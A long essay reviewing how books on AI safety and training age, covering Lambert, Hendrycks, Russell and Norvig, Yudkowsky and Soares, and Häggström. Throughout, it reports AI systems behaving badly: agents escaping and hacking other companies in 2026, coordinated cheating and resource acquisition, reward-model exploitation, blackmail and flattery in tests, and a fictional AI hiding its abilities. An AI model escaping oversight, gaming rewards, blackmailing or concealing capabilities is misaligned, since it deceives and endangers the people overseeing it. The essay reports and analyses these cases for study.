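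Lambert's admission that his book's title was a little outdated seems fair, and the publisher's description makes the problem worse. According to the catalogue page, he "concentrates exclusively on RLHF", but the book also covers RLVR, tool use and distillation. Someone looking for a book on how companies train reasoning models could easily overlook this one.

### Hendrycks: a 2024 text with a 2025 copyright page

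Hendrycks's textbook is older than its copyright page suggests. The page dates the first edition to 2025, but the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) announced that the text was already free to read online, and invited applications for the accompanying course by 31 May 2024. The cataloguing data in the front matter is dated 28 September 2024, so Hendrycks may have made changes over the summer. Even so, he finished before anyone had named RLVR and before R1 was released, both of which a student would expect to find in a textbook dated 2025.

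In *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks calls research on AI risk "rapidly evolving" and says that no single book could cover all of it. He deliberately relies on "time-tested" frameworks from engineering, economics, biology and other established fields. The chapters on safety engineering, complex systems and collective action take up about 187 pages, or 38% of the text. The chapters on AI fundamentals, single-agent safety and governance, which depend most on current machines and law, take up about 174 pages.

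| Chapter | Pages (approximate) | Condition in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic risks | 48 | Categories sound, agents in an odd place |
| 2. AI fundamentals | 64 | Basics sound, reasoning models missing |
| 3. Single-agent safety | 61 | Problems more pressing, methods thin |
| 4. Safety engineering | 62 | Hardly dated |
| 5. Complex systems | 41 | Hardly dated |
| 6. Machine ethics | 79 | Philosophy sound, one proposal passed over |
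| 7. Collective action | 84 | Hardly dated |
| 8. Governance | 49 | Options sound, law missing |

### Hendrycks on machines, methods and law

Chapter 2, which the introduction describes as an explanation of "current AI systems", spends five pages on scaling laws, the formulas that predict how much a model improves with more parameters, data and training computation. In 2024, current systems were models that learned mainly by predicting text, and the formulas still describe that first stage of training. But they are now an incomplete account of why models get better. OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024, and companies have since improved their models a great deal through reinforcement learning and by giving them longer to think.

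Hendrycks left a full treatment of reinforcement learning out of the print edition for lack of space. Chapter 2 covers all the types of machine learning in about four pages. The separate treatment of reinforcement learning is in an appendix to the web edition of *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, alongside appendices on utility functions and evolutionary game theory. The cut was reasonable in early 2024, when chatbots had drawn attention away from reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek's R1 renewed interest in it within a year.

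Apart from the title of chapter 3, the only heading in the book that mentions AI agents is "Unleashing AI Agents", which appears between bioterrorism and persuasive AI in the part of chapter 1 about malicious use. People can still release agents maliciously, but most agents are now commercial products that companies have trained to be useful. Their failures therefore belong at least as much in the chapters on accidents and loss of control.

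Chapter 3 has about 17 pages on monitoring, much of it about how to see inside a neural network. The Center for AI Safety illustrated this part with an artificial image that strongly activates one neuron, beside photographs that activate the same neuron. Examining single neurons this way works quite well for models that recognise pictures. In language models, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers have largely moved on to methods that look for patterns across many neurons. The book also predates the debate about overseeing models by reading their written-out reasoning, which depends on models that barely existed at the time.

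Chapter 3 of Hendrycks's book has a heading called "Tail Risk: AI Evaluator Gaming". A tail risk is an unlikely event with very bad consequences, and the evaluator here is an AI system that grades another one. While training R1, DeepSeek found that long training against reward models taught the model to exploit them, which is a mild version of the same problem. The heading is arguably about the catastrophic version, which has not happened, but a teacher using the book now would want to explain that the mild version is routine and that developers plan their training around it.

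The chapter's biggest weakness is its balance. Hendrycks gives about ten pages to why AI systems might seek power and about two to "Techniques to Control AI Systems". The ten pages have become more relevant as companies train models to pursue objectives over long tasks. Two pages were too few even in 2024, when developers already had RLHF, constitutional AI and DPO. They could not have covered Anthropic's finding that training on examples of bad behaviour may improve a test score and little else. A student who had read only this book would be well prepared to explain why alignment is difficult, but not what companies do about it.

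The governance chapter is a similar case. It mostly sets out options: standards, liability, targeted taxes, public ownership and international agreements. New laws are unlikely to make such a list wrong, but they can make it insufficient, and readers who need to know what the law requires will have to look elsewhere. The section on standards and regulations is about two pages long. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Between those dates, President Trump revoked the order on which much of American federal policy had rested. California passed a law on frontier models in September 2025.

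The last part of the governance chapter argues that governments can regulate AI through computing power because it is "Physical, Excludable, and Quantifiable". The first two properties have held up, and the American restrictions on exporting chips to China depend on both. The third has become more doubtful. Biden's order and the AI Act both used the total computation spent on training to identify models that needed extra attention, with thresholds of 10^26 and 10^25 operations. Governments can still count chips, but the number of training operations is a worse guide to ability than it was in 2024, because a model can also improve by using more computation on each question or by learning from a stronger model, as Alibaba's distilled model did.

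### Hendrycks on engineering, systems and games

The chapters on general frameworks have to pass the same test, which is whether they help a reader understand AI in 2026. Safety engineering does well. One of its tools is to measure reliability in nines, so that a system that works 99.9% of the time has three nines:

number of nines = −log₁₀(failure rate)

Gray Swan's figures for cheating by AI agents came out more than two years after the textbook went online, but the formula still applies to them. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, which gives it about 2.1 nines of honesty. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, which gives it 0.2 nines. Reliability matters even more when agents work through long tasks. If each step goes right 99% of the time and every step has to succeed, a task of 100 steps succeeds only about 37% of the time.

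The same chapter covers fault trees, fail-safes and the principle of giving each part of a system no more access than it needs. Engineers developed these for other kinds of system, and none of them depends on how a language model learns. They are arguably more useful now, because the need to restrict access is easier to see for an agent with a company's passwords than for a chatbot that only answers questions.

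Events have supplied good examples for Chapters 5 and 7. Chapter 5 covers complex systems, whose behaviour is hard to predict from their parts, and 10,000 agents working on one mathematical problem are a better example than anything available in 2024. Chapter 7 covers collective action problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and everyone ends up worse off. The race between AI companies that Ord described is a standard case.

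Chapter 7 may fit the race between companies better than groups of agents. Game theory usually assumes players with different interests, and Hendrycks gives about 15 pages to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players can each gain by betraying the other. Thousands of copies of one model, working for one company on one task, may have much less to gain from betrayal. They could instead fail because every copy makes the same mistake. The theory is still correct, but a lecturer would have to decide where it applies.

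Chapter 6, on ethics, is the second longest, after chapter 7. Its accounts of wellbeing, preferences and fairness draw on arguments that philosophers and economists have had for decades, and they have not dated. The exception is a proposal to build a moral parliament into AI systems, in which delegates for different moral theories bargain over what to do. Anthropic used a written constitution instead. Like Russell's proposal for uncertain machines, the parliament has been passed over, but nobody has shown that it would fail, and it might still be revived.

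Hendrycks's choice to rely on general frameworks has largely worked, but it would have worked almost however the field developed. A chapter on the prisoner's dilemma is so general that it can't go out of date, but readers learn little from it about AI in particular. The book therefore works better in a course that already has other readings on methods and law. The open-access licence allows teachers to copy the text but not to publish altered versions, so a lecturer who wants longer coverage of control techniques has to write it separately.

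### *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*: ten years between editions

Russell and Norvig's textbook is revised much less often. The third edition came out in December 2009 and the fourth in April 2020. In 2012 a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the boom in deep learning. For about seven and a half years after that, a student who bought the latest edition got a book that predated the boom.

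By the formula for the average age of a text, with 124 months between editions and, say, 12 months of production, the average reader of the third edition had a text about 74 months old. Cutting production to four months would have lowered that only to 66 months, because most of the age came from the gap between editions.

In the third edition, the chapter on natural language processing opened with n-gram models, which predict the next word by counting how often it has followed the previous few. The fourth edition kept n-grams and added a separate chapter on deep learning for language. That chapter covers transformers, the design behind today's language models, and describes GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, as part of the state of the art.

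OpenAI published GPT-3 about a month after the fourth edition came out, and released ChatGPT two and a half years later. A reader of the fourth edition can so learn how a language model works, but not how developers turn one into an assistant. The account of transformers is still correct, but a subject that now dominates the field gets only part of one chapter in a book of more than a thousand pages.

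The fourth edition's safety revisions span several chapters. Earlier editions had defined the goal of AI as building machines that achieve the objectives we give them. Russell had come to think this was a mistake, so the first chapter now introduces the value alignment problem. A chapter on decision-making includes the argument that an uncertain machine has a reason to let people switch it off. Later chapters cover games in which a machine helps a person whose goals it does not know, and ways to infer goals from behaviour. A chapter near the end covers the ethics and safety of AI more generally.

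The same argument about uncertainty appears in *Human Compatible*, but it has aged differently there. The trade book presents it as a way to keep control of advanced AI, so it matters a good deal that companies took a different approach. The textbook teaches it as decision theory, alongside many other models that nobody uses in exactly the form given. Students can learn something true by working through the calculation, whatever companies do.

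It is not clear whether a fifth edition is on the way. If the gap is as long as the last one, it will appear in about 2030. By then, readers of the fourth edition will have grown up with AI agents, but its description of the state of the art predates GPT-3.

### Known topics, given too little room

In all three textbooks, the subjects that later seemed to be missing had usually been mentioned, but only briefly. Lambert's first draft cited WebGPT, but he did not write a chapter on tool use for another eleven months. Hendrycks wrote about reinforcement learning and left the fuller account to a web appendix. Russell and Norvig described GPT-2 in a few paragraphs. These writers were among the best-informed people in the field and knew about the topics they underplayed, but they misjudged how important those topics would become. Peer reviewers and editors would probably have made the same mistake.

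The mathematics in all three is still correct, including the policy gradient, the nines of reliability and the value of deferring to an uncertain owner's judgement. Few of the factual statements have proved false. The texts have aged mostly in their descriptions of what counts as current, established or unlikely, and in the number of pages they gave to those descriptions.

The books differ in how much they depend on current practice. Lambert's is nearly all about methods. In April 2025 it had at most a page on misalignment and the role of RLHF, while Hendrycks's book had about two pages on how to control AI systems and many more on why they should be controlled. Readers of Hendrycks now need something on methods and law, and readers of Russell and Norvig need a second book on language models. Lambert's readers need only the papers of the past few months, but that list will grow quickly. His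 book was the most up to date of the three when it went on sale, and it will probably be the first to need a new edition.

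## Writing a book so that it dates slowly

Authors have some control over how fast a book dates, since they choose how much it relies on facts that are likely to change and how to word the ones they can't leave out. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a good test of this because Yudkowsky and Soares based it on a distinction between what people can and cannot predict, and much has happened in AI in the fifteen months since it came out.

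### Hard calls and easy calls

The book's introduction divides predictions into hard calls and easy calls. A hard call depends on details nobody knows, such as which company will build a system and in what year. An easy call holds however the details turn out. *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, a favourable review, cites two of the book's examples. Nobody knows which lottery numbers you will choose or which will come up, but you almost certainly won't win. Nobody can predict where each molecule of an ice cube in hot water will end up, but the ice will melt.

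Yudkowsky and Soares say they can make one easy prediction about AI. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes it as the prediction that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. LessWrong's *IABIED* (2025) quotes their full thesis, that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. They decline to predict when, and write that they don't know whether ten years are left.

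Yudkowsky was less careful about dates in the past. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) notes that he once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The new book can't fail in that way because it gives no date, but that is a low standard to meet.

The distinction also protects the argument from news about particular models. The overall chance of catastrophe is a sum over the paths AI might take:

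chance of catastrophe = sum of (chance of each path × chance of catastrophe on that path)

News mostly changes how likely each path is. Suppose a sudden leap in ability and a gradual rise are equally likely. If catastrophe is 95% likely on both paths, learning that progress is gradual leaves the overall risk at 95%. If catastrophe is 95% likely after a leap but 25% likely after a gradual rise, the overall risk starts at 60% and the same news lowers it to 25%. These numbers are invented, but the main disagreement about the book is over which case is closer to the truth.

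Collier favours the second in *More Was Possible* (2025), arguing that the authors' certainty depends on fast takeoff, a sharp jump from below human ability to far above it. The introduction covers fast takeoff in two sentences. Without such a jump, Collier argues, engineers could learn from systems much like the dangerous one, and humanity would have more than one try. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of the review that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff.

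The online supplement to the book explains why with a comparison to people who try to enslave young dragons. However slowly the dragons grow, they can eventually win, and whatever kept them obedient before then has to keep working. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) answer that there is a wide range between powerless and unstoppable. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. They argue that engineers would find and fix problems while AI systems were in that range.

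The main question is therefore whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to the first one that could win. In Anthropic's experiments, training on test-like cases didn't carry over, but other kinds of training did. These results justify some doubt, but not the authors' near-certainty.

### The argument and its examples, fifteen months on

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the central claim remains untested, but some of its premises look more plausible than they did in September 2025. MIRI's anniversary post, which Yudkowsky and Soares wrote with Duncan Sabien, describes AI agents at OpenAI that escaped in May 2026, got onto the internet and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources.

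Yudkowsky and Soares had argued that training a system to succeed makes it pursue goals tenaciously, and these incidents fit that argument well. They are much weaker evidence that an AI's goals will be alien to us, since students also cheat to complete assigned tasks.

The word "current" is the part of the thesis most likely to date. Developers still train language models and then apply reinforcement learning, so the condition covers the systems of December 2026. But if someone builds a safe superintelligence in 2035 by a somewhat different method, readers will argue about whether that method was "remotely like" the ones the thesis refers to.

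The book's examples from real models have aged in different ways. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that OpenAI's o1 still seemed "shallow" compared with a twelve-year-old. Because they named the model, the remark can stand as a judgement of o1, but readers can no longer learn much from it about the best systems. They also described a security test in which o1 found that the server it was supposed to break into had not started, and then found a way to start it that revealed the secret. This was striking in 2025 but seems mild after the incidents of 2026, so the example now understates their case.

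Another example, Sydney, was already dated when the book was published. Sydney was the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage in 2023. Collier pointed out that such overt hostility had become extremely rare in ChatGPT, which then had 700 million weekly users, and that the book never mentions that developers had found ways to deal with it.

### Sable and the Riemann hypothesis

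Chapters 7 to 9 tell the story of Sable, a fictional AI that escapes from its developer, Galvanic, and eventually destroys humanity. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, explains that the authors chose an especially slow and comprehensible path from the plausible ones. They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and gone straight from the start of chapter 7 to chapter 9, but they thought readers would find this less believable.

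Sable has several abilities that went beyond the models of the time. It remembers what it learns, thinks in long lists of numbers instead of words, and works as a single mind across 200,000 processors. 80,000 Hours dropped or simplified all of these when it retold the story in a video, *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* AI in Context's notes to the video, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explain that the video's Sable reasons in ordinary tokens and runs as many separate copies. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem sound more like the video's Sable than the book's.

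The retelling suggests that the plot doesn't need the book's more speculative technology. It can't show that the ending is likely, because the people retelling the story chose to keep it.

Galvanic sets Sable to work on mathematics problems, evidently including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On page 128, Sable solves a few of the others. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis too, but holds back because a proof would attract too much attention.

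On 20 November 2026, about 17 months after the book's text lock, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines long in the proof-checking language Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the forecast date for a proof on the site Metaculus was in the 2040s as recently as July, and about 2035 just before the announcement.

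Yudkowsky and Soares therefore chose a problem that AI turned out to be able to solve much sooner than forecasters expected. But they hadn't predicted a date, and the choice was traditional. Bostrom used the same problem in *Superintelligence*, in a thought experiment about an AI that converts the solar system into computing hardware to work on a proof. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* tentatively traces the idea to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

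After the announcement, Yudkowsky wrote that people had named the hypothesis in advance as the obvious "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Bostrom and LessWrong contributors had instead used it to show how a harmless-sounding request could lead to disaster. In their version, the danger is that the AI would turn the solar system into computing hardware while still working on the problem, but Claude needed far less hardware than that.

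The real proof also had little in common with the plot. Alpöge chose the approach, Claude outpaced him towards the end, and they published the result. The part about concealment remains untested, because a model that successfully hid such an ability would leave no proof for anyone to find.

Yudkowsky argues that the methods are alarming because they should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including building better AI. Williams thinks the skill may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems in those fields and still struggle to plan a wedding.

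Page 128 has dated as storytelling. In 2025, a machine that proved the Riemann hypothesis would have been far beyond any that existed, but a company has now announced a proof. One possible replacement is P versus NP, a famous open question about whether problems with easily checked answers are also easy to solve, but that might not last either. Mowshowitz reports that prediction markets' odds of someone resolving it before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in a week, though he thinks the markets overreacted.

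### When new evidence changes nothing

A book can also date slowly because its claims are too general for any news to count against them. Collier calls the authors' thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". In chapter 2, for example, they argue that developers grow AI systems instead of crafting them, and so can't control what the systems will value. But Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected people to craft AI by hand. If the conclusion follows whether AI is grown or crafted, it depends less on AI being grown than the chapter implies. Collier adds that in 2008 the authors could already have answered all the objections in chapter 5.

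Barnett and colleagues make a similar complaint about the evidence. They have a stake in the matter, because they run an AI company, Mechanize, and say critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. The book's supplement lists six kinds of bad behaviour by real models as signs of "alien drives", including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 in a test, cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and extreme flattery by ChatGPT. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all these things.

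The supplement discounts good behaviour by language models. Yudkowsky and Soares call the models "noisy sources of evidence" because developers have trained them to imitate people and seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings in home-made cookies plans to poison the office.

The authors are partly right. A model trained to sound friendly will sound friendly whatever its goals are, so friendly conversation is weak evidence, and blackmail despite that training is stronger evidence. But if bad behaviour makes the theory more likely, its absence must make the theory at least slightly less likely. Good behaviour should also count for more in situations that developers didn't train for, especially when the model has no sign that it is being tested. The authors could have specified such a test and said which result would lower their confidence.

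One defender, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, objected to the insistence that only empirical evidence should count. The objection is fair, since nobody can safely run the experiment that would settle the question, and people do act on sound reasoning about things they haven't tried. But it doesn't answer Collier, who accepts that an internally consistent argument for doom exists and says the book fails to make it.

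Carlsmith's report shows that an argument can be general and still be updated with new evidence. Because he gave each premise its own probability, a reader who learns something about one premise can change its probability and recalculate. His overall estimate soon went out of date, but readers could see that it had changed. Yudkowsky and Soares avoided that kind of ageing, so their readers have no obvious way to tell how much any new finding should matter.

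### Dates, older disciplines and length

Authors can't avoid every fact about current technology, but they can give the year for those they include. Yudkowsky and Soares propose making it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips "from 2024" without international monitoring. Without the year, the limit would allow more computing power with each new generation of chips, which is the opposite of what they want. In the Sable story, they mention a model that OpenAI distilled "back in 2025", which will read naturally in any later year.

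Adding a date to a claim stops it from becoming false, but the claim may still be of no use to a reader. Dates help most with thresholds, prices and comparisons, where the reader needs to know exactly what the author meant. They help much less in a chapter on training methods, because a reader who learns that a method was the best in 2024 still has to find out what replaced it.

Another approach is to borrow from older disciplines, as Hendrycks did with safety engineering. Yudkowsky and Soares draw on the Chernobyl disaster, computer security and space probes, which engineers can't repair after launch. New AI models won't change this material, so it dates slowly. The comparison with AI may still be a poor fit, which can be a problem from the day the book is published.

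The book's comparison with evolution is a good example. Natural selection shaped people to reproduce, but they ended up with desires such as a taste for ice cream, so the book predicts that training will give AI similarly unpredictable goals. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution can only adjust the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life, while training directly adjusts every connection in a neural network. They think training is closer to how a person learns in childhood, and that upbringing predicts a good deal about what an adult will value. The biology that both sides rely on is unlikely to date, so readers could have the same argument in 2040.

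Keeping the book short also helps. Bernoff advises authors writing about fast-changing technology to aim for 25,000 to 40,000 words, because every extra word takes time to write, review and edit. A short book also has fewer statements that can become outdated. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is probably longer than Bernoff recommends, at 272 pages according to Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*. However, Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Hard Calls and Easy Calls* that they moved background and inessential detail to the book's website.

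Cutting pages weakens a book if those pages would have supported the argument. The two sentences on fast takeoff are the obvious example, at least for readers who agree with Collier that the rest depends on them. A short text can also be slow to publish, as Carlsmith's shortened report was.

### Lambert's fear that his book would be "aged out"

Bernoff also recommends writing about strategy instead of product features. He estimates that a strategy book lasts about three years and a guide to features only months. These are an editor's rules of thumb, but Lambert similarly gave most of the space in a technical book to intuitions and history. His drafts are the best available evidence for this approach, since the history chapter needed far less revision than the one on reinforcement learning algorithms.

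He still worried that the book would be "aged out by the time it was published", he recalls in Interconnects' *I wrote an AI textbook*. He feared that the field would move on and that AI models would soon write better textbooks than he could. The publishing process wore him down as he watched the field change. The worry also made him more willing to use AI for editing and for writing a few explanatory sentences, which he estimates make up well under 1% of the book.

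He later said that the fear "turned out to be really wrong?" and that he was more confident in the book's staying power than when he began in 2024, because models had turned out worse at writing non-fiction than expected. They could find tiny errors in a manuscript of 200 to 300 pages, but a whole chapter written by one would be muddled and contain random conceptual mistakes. He expects people to do most of the work on the best textbooks for another two to five years.

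This answers only half of his original worry. If models write poor textbooks, his book has less competition, but its chapters on methods will date just as fast. Elsewhere in the post he gives a better reason for confidence. He wanted to put methods such as rejection sampling and character training in one place because the web has very little about them. Readers may keep using an ageing account if nobody has written a newer one.

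Lambert was also judging his own book, while he was still selling it and only weeks after it came out. Almost any competent textbook is useful weeks after publication. Better evidence would be whether lecturers still assign it in 2028, and how many pages they tell students to skip.

### Does slow publication filter out fads?

A slow author may also choose better material. Many new training methods attract attention for only a few months, and an author who waits can leave those out. An author who recommended Tülu 3's recipe just before R1 came out would have known six months later not to recommend it.

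The effect could be large in principle. Suppose a fraction f of new methods last indefinitely, and the rest fade with a half-life of h months. Among the methods still in use after t months, the share that will last is:

f ÷ (f + (1 − f) × 2^(−t/h))

If a fifth of new methods last and the rest have a half-life of six months, an author who writes about a method as soon as it appears has a 20% chance of picking a lasting one. The chance rises to 50% for a method still in use after a year, and to 80% after two years. These inputs are invented too, and the calculation ignores the drawback of waiting, which is that the book contains nothing from the last year or two.

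This filtering can happen only before the text is locked, so ten months of selling or slow shipping from an overseas printer does not improve the book. The argument therefore supports long writing and reviewing periods but does not justify slow production.

Waiting to see which methods last can also lead an author to cut ones that later catch on. On-policy distillation spread slowly, and an author who kept only widely used methods would have cut it in 2024. Lambert's drafts also offer little support for this approach. None of the larger changes he announced in January 2026 removed a method that had faded, although his revisions to match current practice may have included some cuts.

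To test this idea, a researcher would need books and surveys with known lock dates. They could list the methods each one recommends, note each method's age at the lock, and check which are still in use three years later. If the filter works, methods that were already a year or two old at the lock should survive noticeably more often than those that were only a few months old. Because a book could score perfectly by recommending nothing newer than PPO, the researcher would also have to count the important methods that the slower authors left out.

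## Afterwords, companion websites, early access and new editions

Even an author who waits to see which methods last has to stop writing eventually, and the field keeps moving after that. The publisher can then add text to a later printing, the author can keep a website, or they can produce a new edition together. Most of these remedies handle a missing topic fairly well, but a book that gives its topics the wrong weight is much harder to fix. Of the eight books followed here, only *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* has gone through full revisions.

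### Russell's afterword

The British reissue of *Human Compatible* came out on 28 September 2023 with a new cover and an afterword (CHAI, *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023*, 2023). CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley. The afterword is on pages 297 to 322, after ten chapters and four technical appendices. Russell says in the preface that it covers developments between 2019 and 2023, the period in which GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released.

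Adding an afterword is cheap because the publisher can leave the rest of the book unchanged. The chapters keep their page numbers, so most of the index still works, and nobody has to copy-edit or proofread the old text again. The publisher therefore describes the book on the copyright page as a reprint with an afterword, not as a second edition.

The drawback is that the dated chapters stay where they are. Chapter 3, on how AI might progress, still starts on page 62, and the afterword comes 235 pages later. Someone who reads from front to back will have followed Russell's whole argument by then, and a student assigned one chapter may never see the afterword.

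Length is a problem too. The ten chapters fill 256 pages. Even if they had no pages on language models and the afterword covered nothing else, the subject would get only 26 of 282 pages, or about 9%. To bring a topic up to a share s of a book with N pages, k of them already on that topic, an author has to add:

(sN − k) ÷ (1 − s) pages

Suppose a 250-page book has 10 pages on language models and its author now thinks they deserve a quarter of the space. An afterword would have to add 70 pages on them to reach that share. Few publishers would want an afterword that long in a trade book, and it would not shorten the sections on topics that now get too much space.

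### Häggström's extra chapter

Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology, published *Tänkande maskiner* ("Thinking Machines") in Swedish in spring 2021. For a later edition he added a chapter of more than 60 pages, *Händelseutvecklingen 2021–2023* (2023) ("Developments 2021–2023"), which he was writing in September 2023. He says in a footnote that GPT-4 would have made the work considerably faster, but that he was too fond of his own prose to use it.

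Häggström revisited his earlier chapters and often cited the page he was correcting. In chapter 3 he had been strongly influenced by the old idea that machines would take over manual jobs first and intellectual and artistic ones much later. He had since come to think that a plumber or carpenter was probably safer from automation than a lawyer or copywriter. In chapter 4 he had written that AI with all the abilities of human intelligence might take a few decades, or a century or more. He was still very uncertain, but his central estimate was now much earlier, and he thought the decisive breakthrough could well come in the 2020s.

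He had also lost confidence in the concept behind chapter 4, which sorted AI into narrow systems, which do one kind of task, and artificial general intelligence, which can do everything people can. GPT-4 was too broad for the first category and had too many weaknesses for the second. He now preferred "transformative AI", a term from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra for AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Between 2020 and 2022, Cotra had moved her median date for it from 2050 to 2040, so a book that quoted 2050 also needed correcting.

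The most substantial corrections are to chapter 7, on alignment. Häggström had placed the most hope in Russell's proposal for machines that learn what people want by observing them. By 2023 he suspected that this was only a special case of the approach Russell wanted to replace. Such a machine can be described as having the fixed objective of making the world match the preferences in people's brains, with a penalty for tampering with those brains. He also admitted that the first edition had ignored RLHF completely, which he called something of a misjudgement because no other alignment method had turned out to matter as much in practice.

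Few authors correct themselves this thoroughly in print. In the added chapter, Häggström fills the gap on RLHF, explains constitutional AI and says plainly where he was wrong. He also tells readers that the mood has changed since chapter 7, from cautious optimism to something closer to worry. But that chapter is still in the book, more than 150 pages earlier.

He had made one correction sooner, on his blog. In the final chapter of the 2021 edition, he had advised readers who wanted to halt AI development to "drop that idea", because the incentives to continue were too strong. On 1 March 2023 Häggström (2023), in *More on OpenAI and the race towards the AI precipice*, translated the passage into English and called it "misguided". He still thought that slowing AI down was precarious, but no longer thought people could safely rule it out. This post appeared about six months before he was writing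 the new chapter, and readers who only had the book had to buy the new edition to get the correction.

The added chapter is now three years old and has itself dated. It describes AI coding tools as useful only for fairly small tasks. It also gives several pages to Superalignment, OpenAI's project to build an AI that would do alignment research. OpenAI had promised the project a fifth of the computing power it had then secured, over four years, but disbanded the team in May 2024. Häggström's argument against relying on RLHF has lasted better. He asked readers to imagine a model writing a 100,000-line program when no human rater could tell whether it contained a hidden trap. This thought experiment from 2023 has become a practical worry now that companies use agents to write much of their code.

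### The paperback of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Trade publishers often bring out a paperback about a year after the hardback, and the author can add something to it. The British paperback of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was due on 17 September 2026, one day short of a year after the British hardback.

The paperback probably contains no new text. Penguin's page lists it at 272 pages, the same number Aberystwyth University's shop gives for the hardback. Neither Penguin's page nor the Portobello Bookshop's listing mentions additions, which publishers have good reason to advertise because new material can persuade hardback owners to buy the book again. One retailer, The Nile, lists 304 pages, which would leave room for a substantial afterword. But that figure comes from a pre-order listing, and page counts supplied before printing are often estimates, so Penguin's number is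 better evidence.

Even if Yudkowsky and Soares had written an afterword, they would have finished it just before the events that did most to date their book. The hardback's text was final three to four months before it went on sale. On the same schedule, the paperback's text would have been final between mid-May and mid-June 2026, before OpenAI's escaped agents began hacking other companies. According to the MIRI anniversary post, OpenAI did not give even a partial account until the end of July, and it emerged in August that things had been much worse than the first announcements implied.

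They put their assessment on LessWrong instead, on 16 September, the day before the paperback was due. It could cover the whole summer because it had no printing schedule. MIRI also gave away 1,000 copies of the ebook to mark the anniversary, so some new readers were starting the book while its authors were reviewing it elsewhere.

### Codes at the end of every chapter

Yudkowsky and Soares had planned for a website from the start. According to East Carolina University's library catalogue, each chapter of their book ends with a QR code, which links to a page about that chapter. MIRI says these pages answer common questions and give background and detail that weren't essential to the book. The site also has a draft treaty, which MIRI's governance team helped write.

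A code is better placed than an afterword because readers reach it as they finish the chapter, when a correction would be most useful. The page it links to has practically unlimited space and can change without a reprint. However, readers have to stop and pick up a phone, and nothing in the printed chapter shows whether the page has changed since their last visit. MIRI also has to keep the same addresses working for as long as people read the book, since it can't alter a code it has already printed.

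These pages were designed mainly to hold extra material, and MIRI does not promise to correct the chapters or follow events. That suits a book whose authors think their argument does not depend on the news. This approach works less well for examples that now understate their case, such as o1's security test. The web page for that chapter would be a good place to describe the incidents of 2026.

MIRI has published no figures on how many people scan the codes. On release day it put out discussion questions and offered reading groups help with facilitation and possibly free copies, which shows that it wanted people to go beyond the printed text. The best evidence that anyone did is that Barnett and colleagues took much of the material they attacked from the online supplement. Critics looking for weak points are hardly typical readers, though.

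From Tool to Actor, the companion site to another book of the same name, about AI and human extinction, has a more promising design for corrections. Its launch post described plans for regular updates after publication, arranged by the book's chapters and by a few themes. One heading was to be "What We Got Wrong", for corrections and updated thinking, and another "What's Changed", for developments since publication. Ord drew a similar distinction in 2024 between a risk he had overestimated and a risk that had really fallen. Readers need to know which kind of change they are reading about, because an error in the original text, unlike a later development, is a reason to trust the rest of it less.

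By May 2026 the site's blog had only two posts, both under "What's Changed". One announced the launch. The other was about Claude Mythos, a new Anthropic model, and began by wondering what a reported "step change" in ability might mean. The corrections page was empty, but that is weak evidence of neglect because the site went up before the book. Keeping a book current this way requires somebody to compare it with the news and write up the differences for years after publication, usually for no extra money.

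### Early access and books that are also websites

Two of the three textbooks are free to read online. Hendrycks offers his whole text on the course website, sells print copies through Taylor & Francis, and has put an audiobook on Spotify. A student in a country where the printed book is expensive or slow to arrive can start reading online immediately.

A free online text can still go out of date. The website's main page has no changelog or revision date, so a reader who finds a passage that looks old can't easily tell whether Hendrycks has left it alone since 2024 or checked it last month. If he has changed the text, the printed book and the audiobook will no longer match it. The clearest known difference between the versions is the web appendix on reinforcement learning.

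Lambert's book shows how much more an author can do with a website, and how much work it takes. He had a free draft online from the first chapters onwards. His publisher, Manning, also sold an early-access edition, which customers could read while he was still working on the book. In his welcome letter to them, Lambert described this edition as a polished version built on the public draft, so they were paying for the editing.

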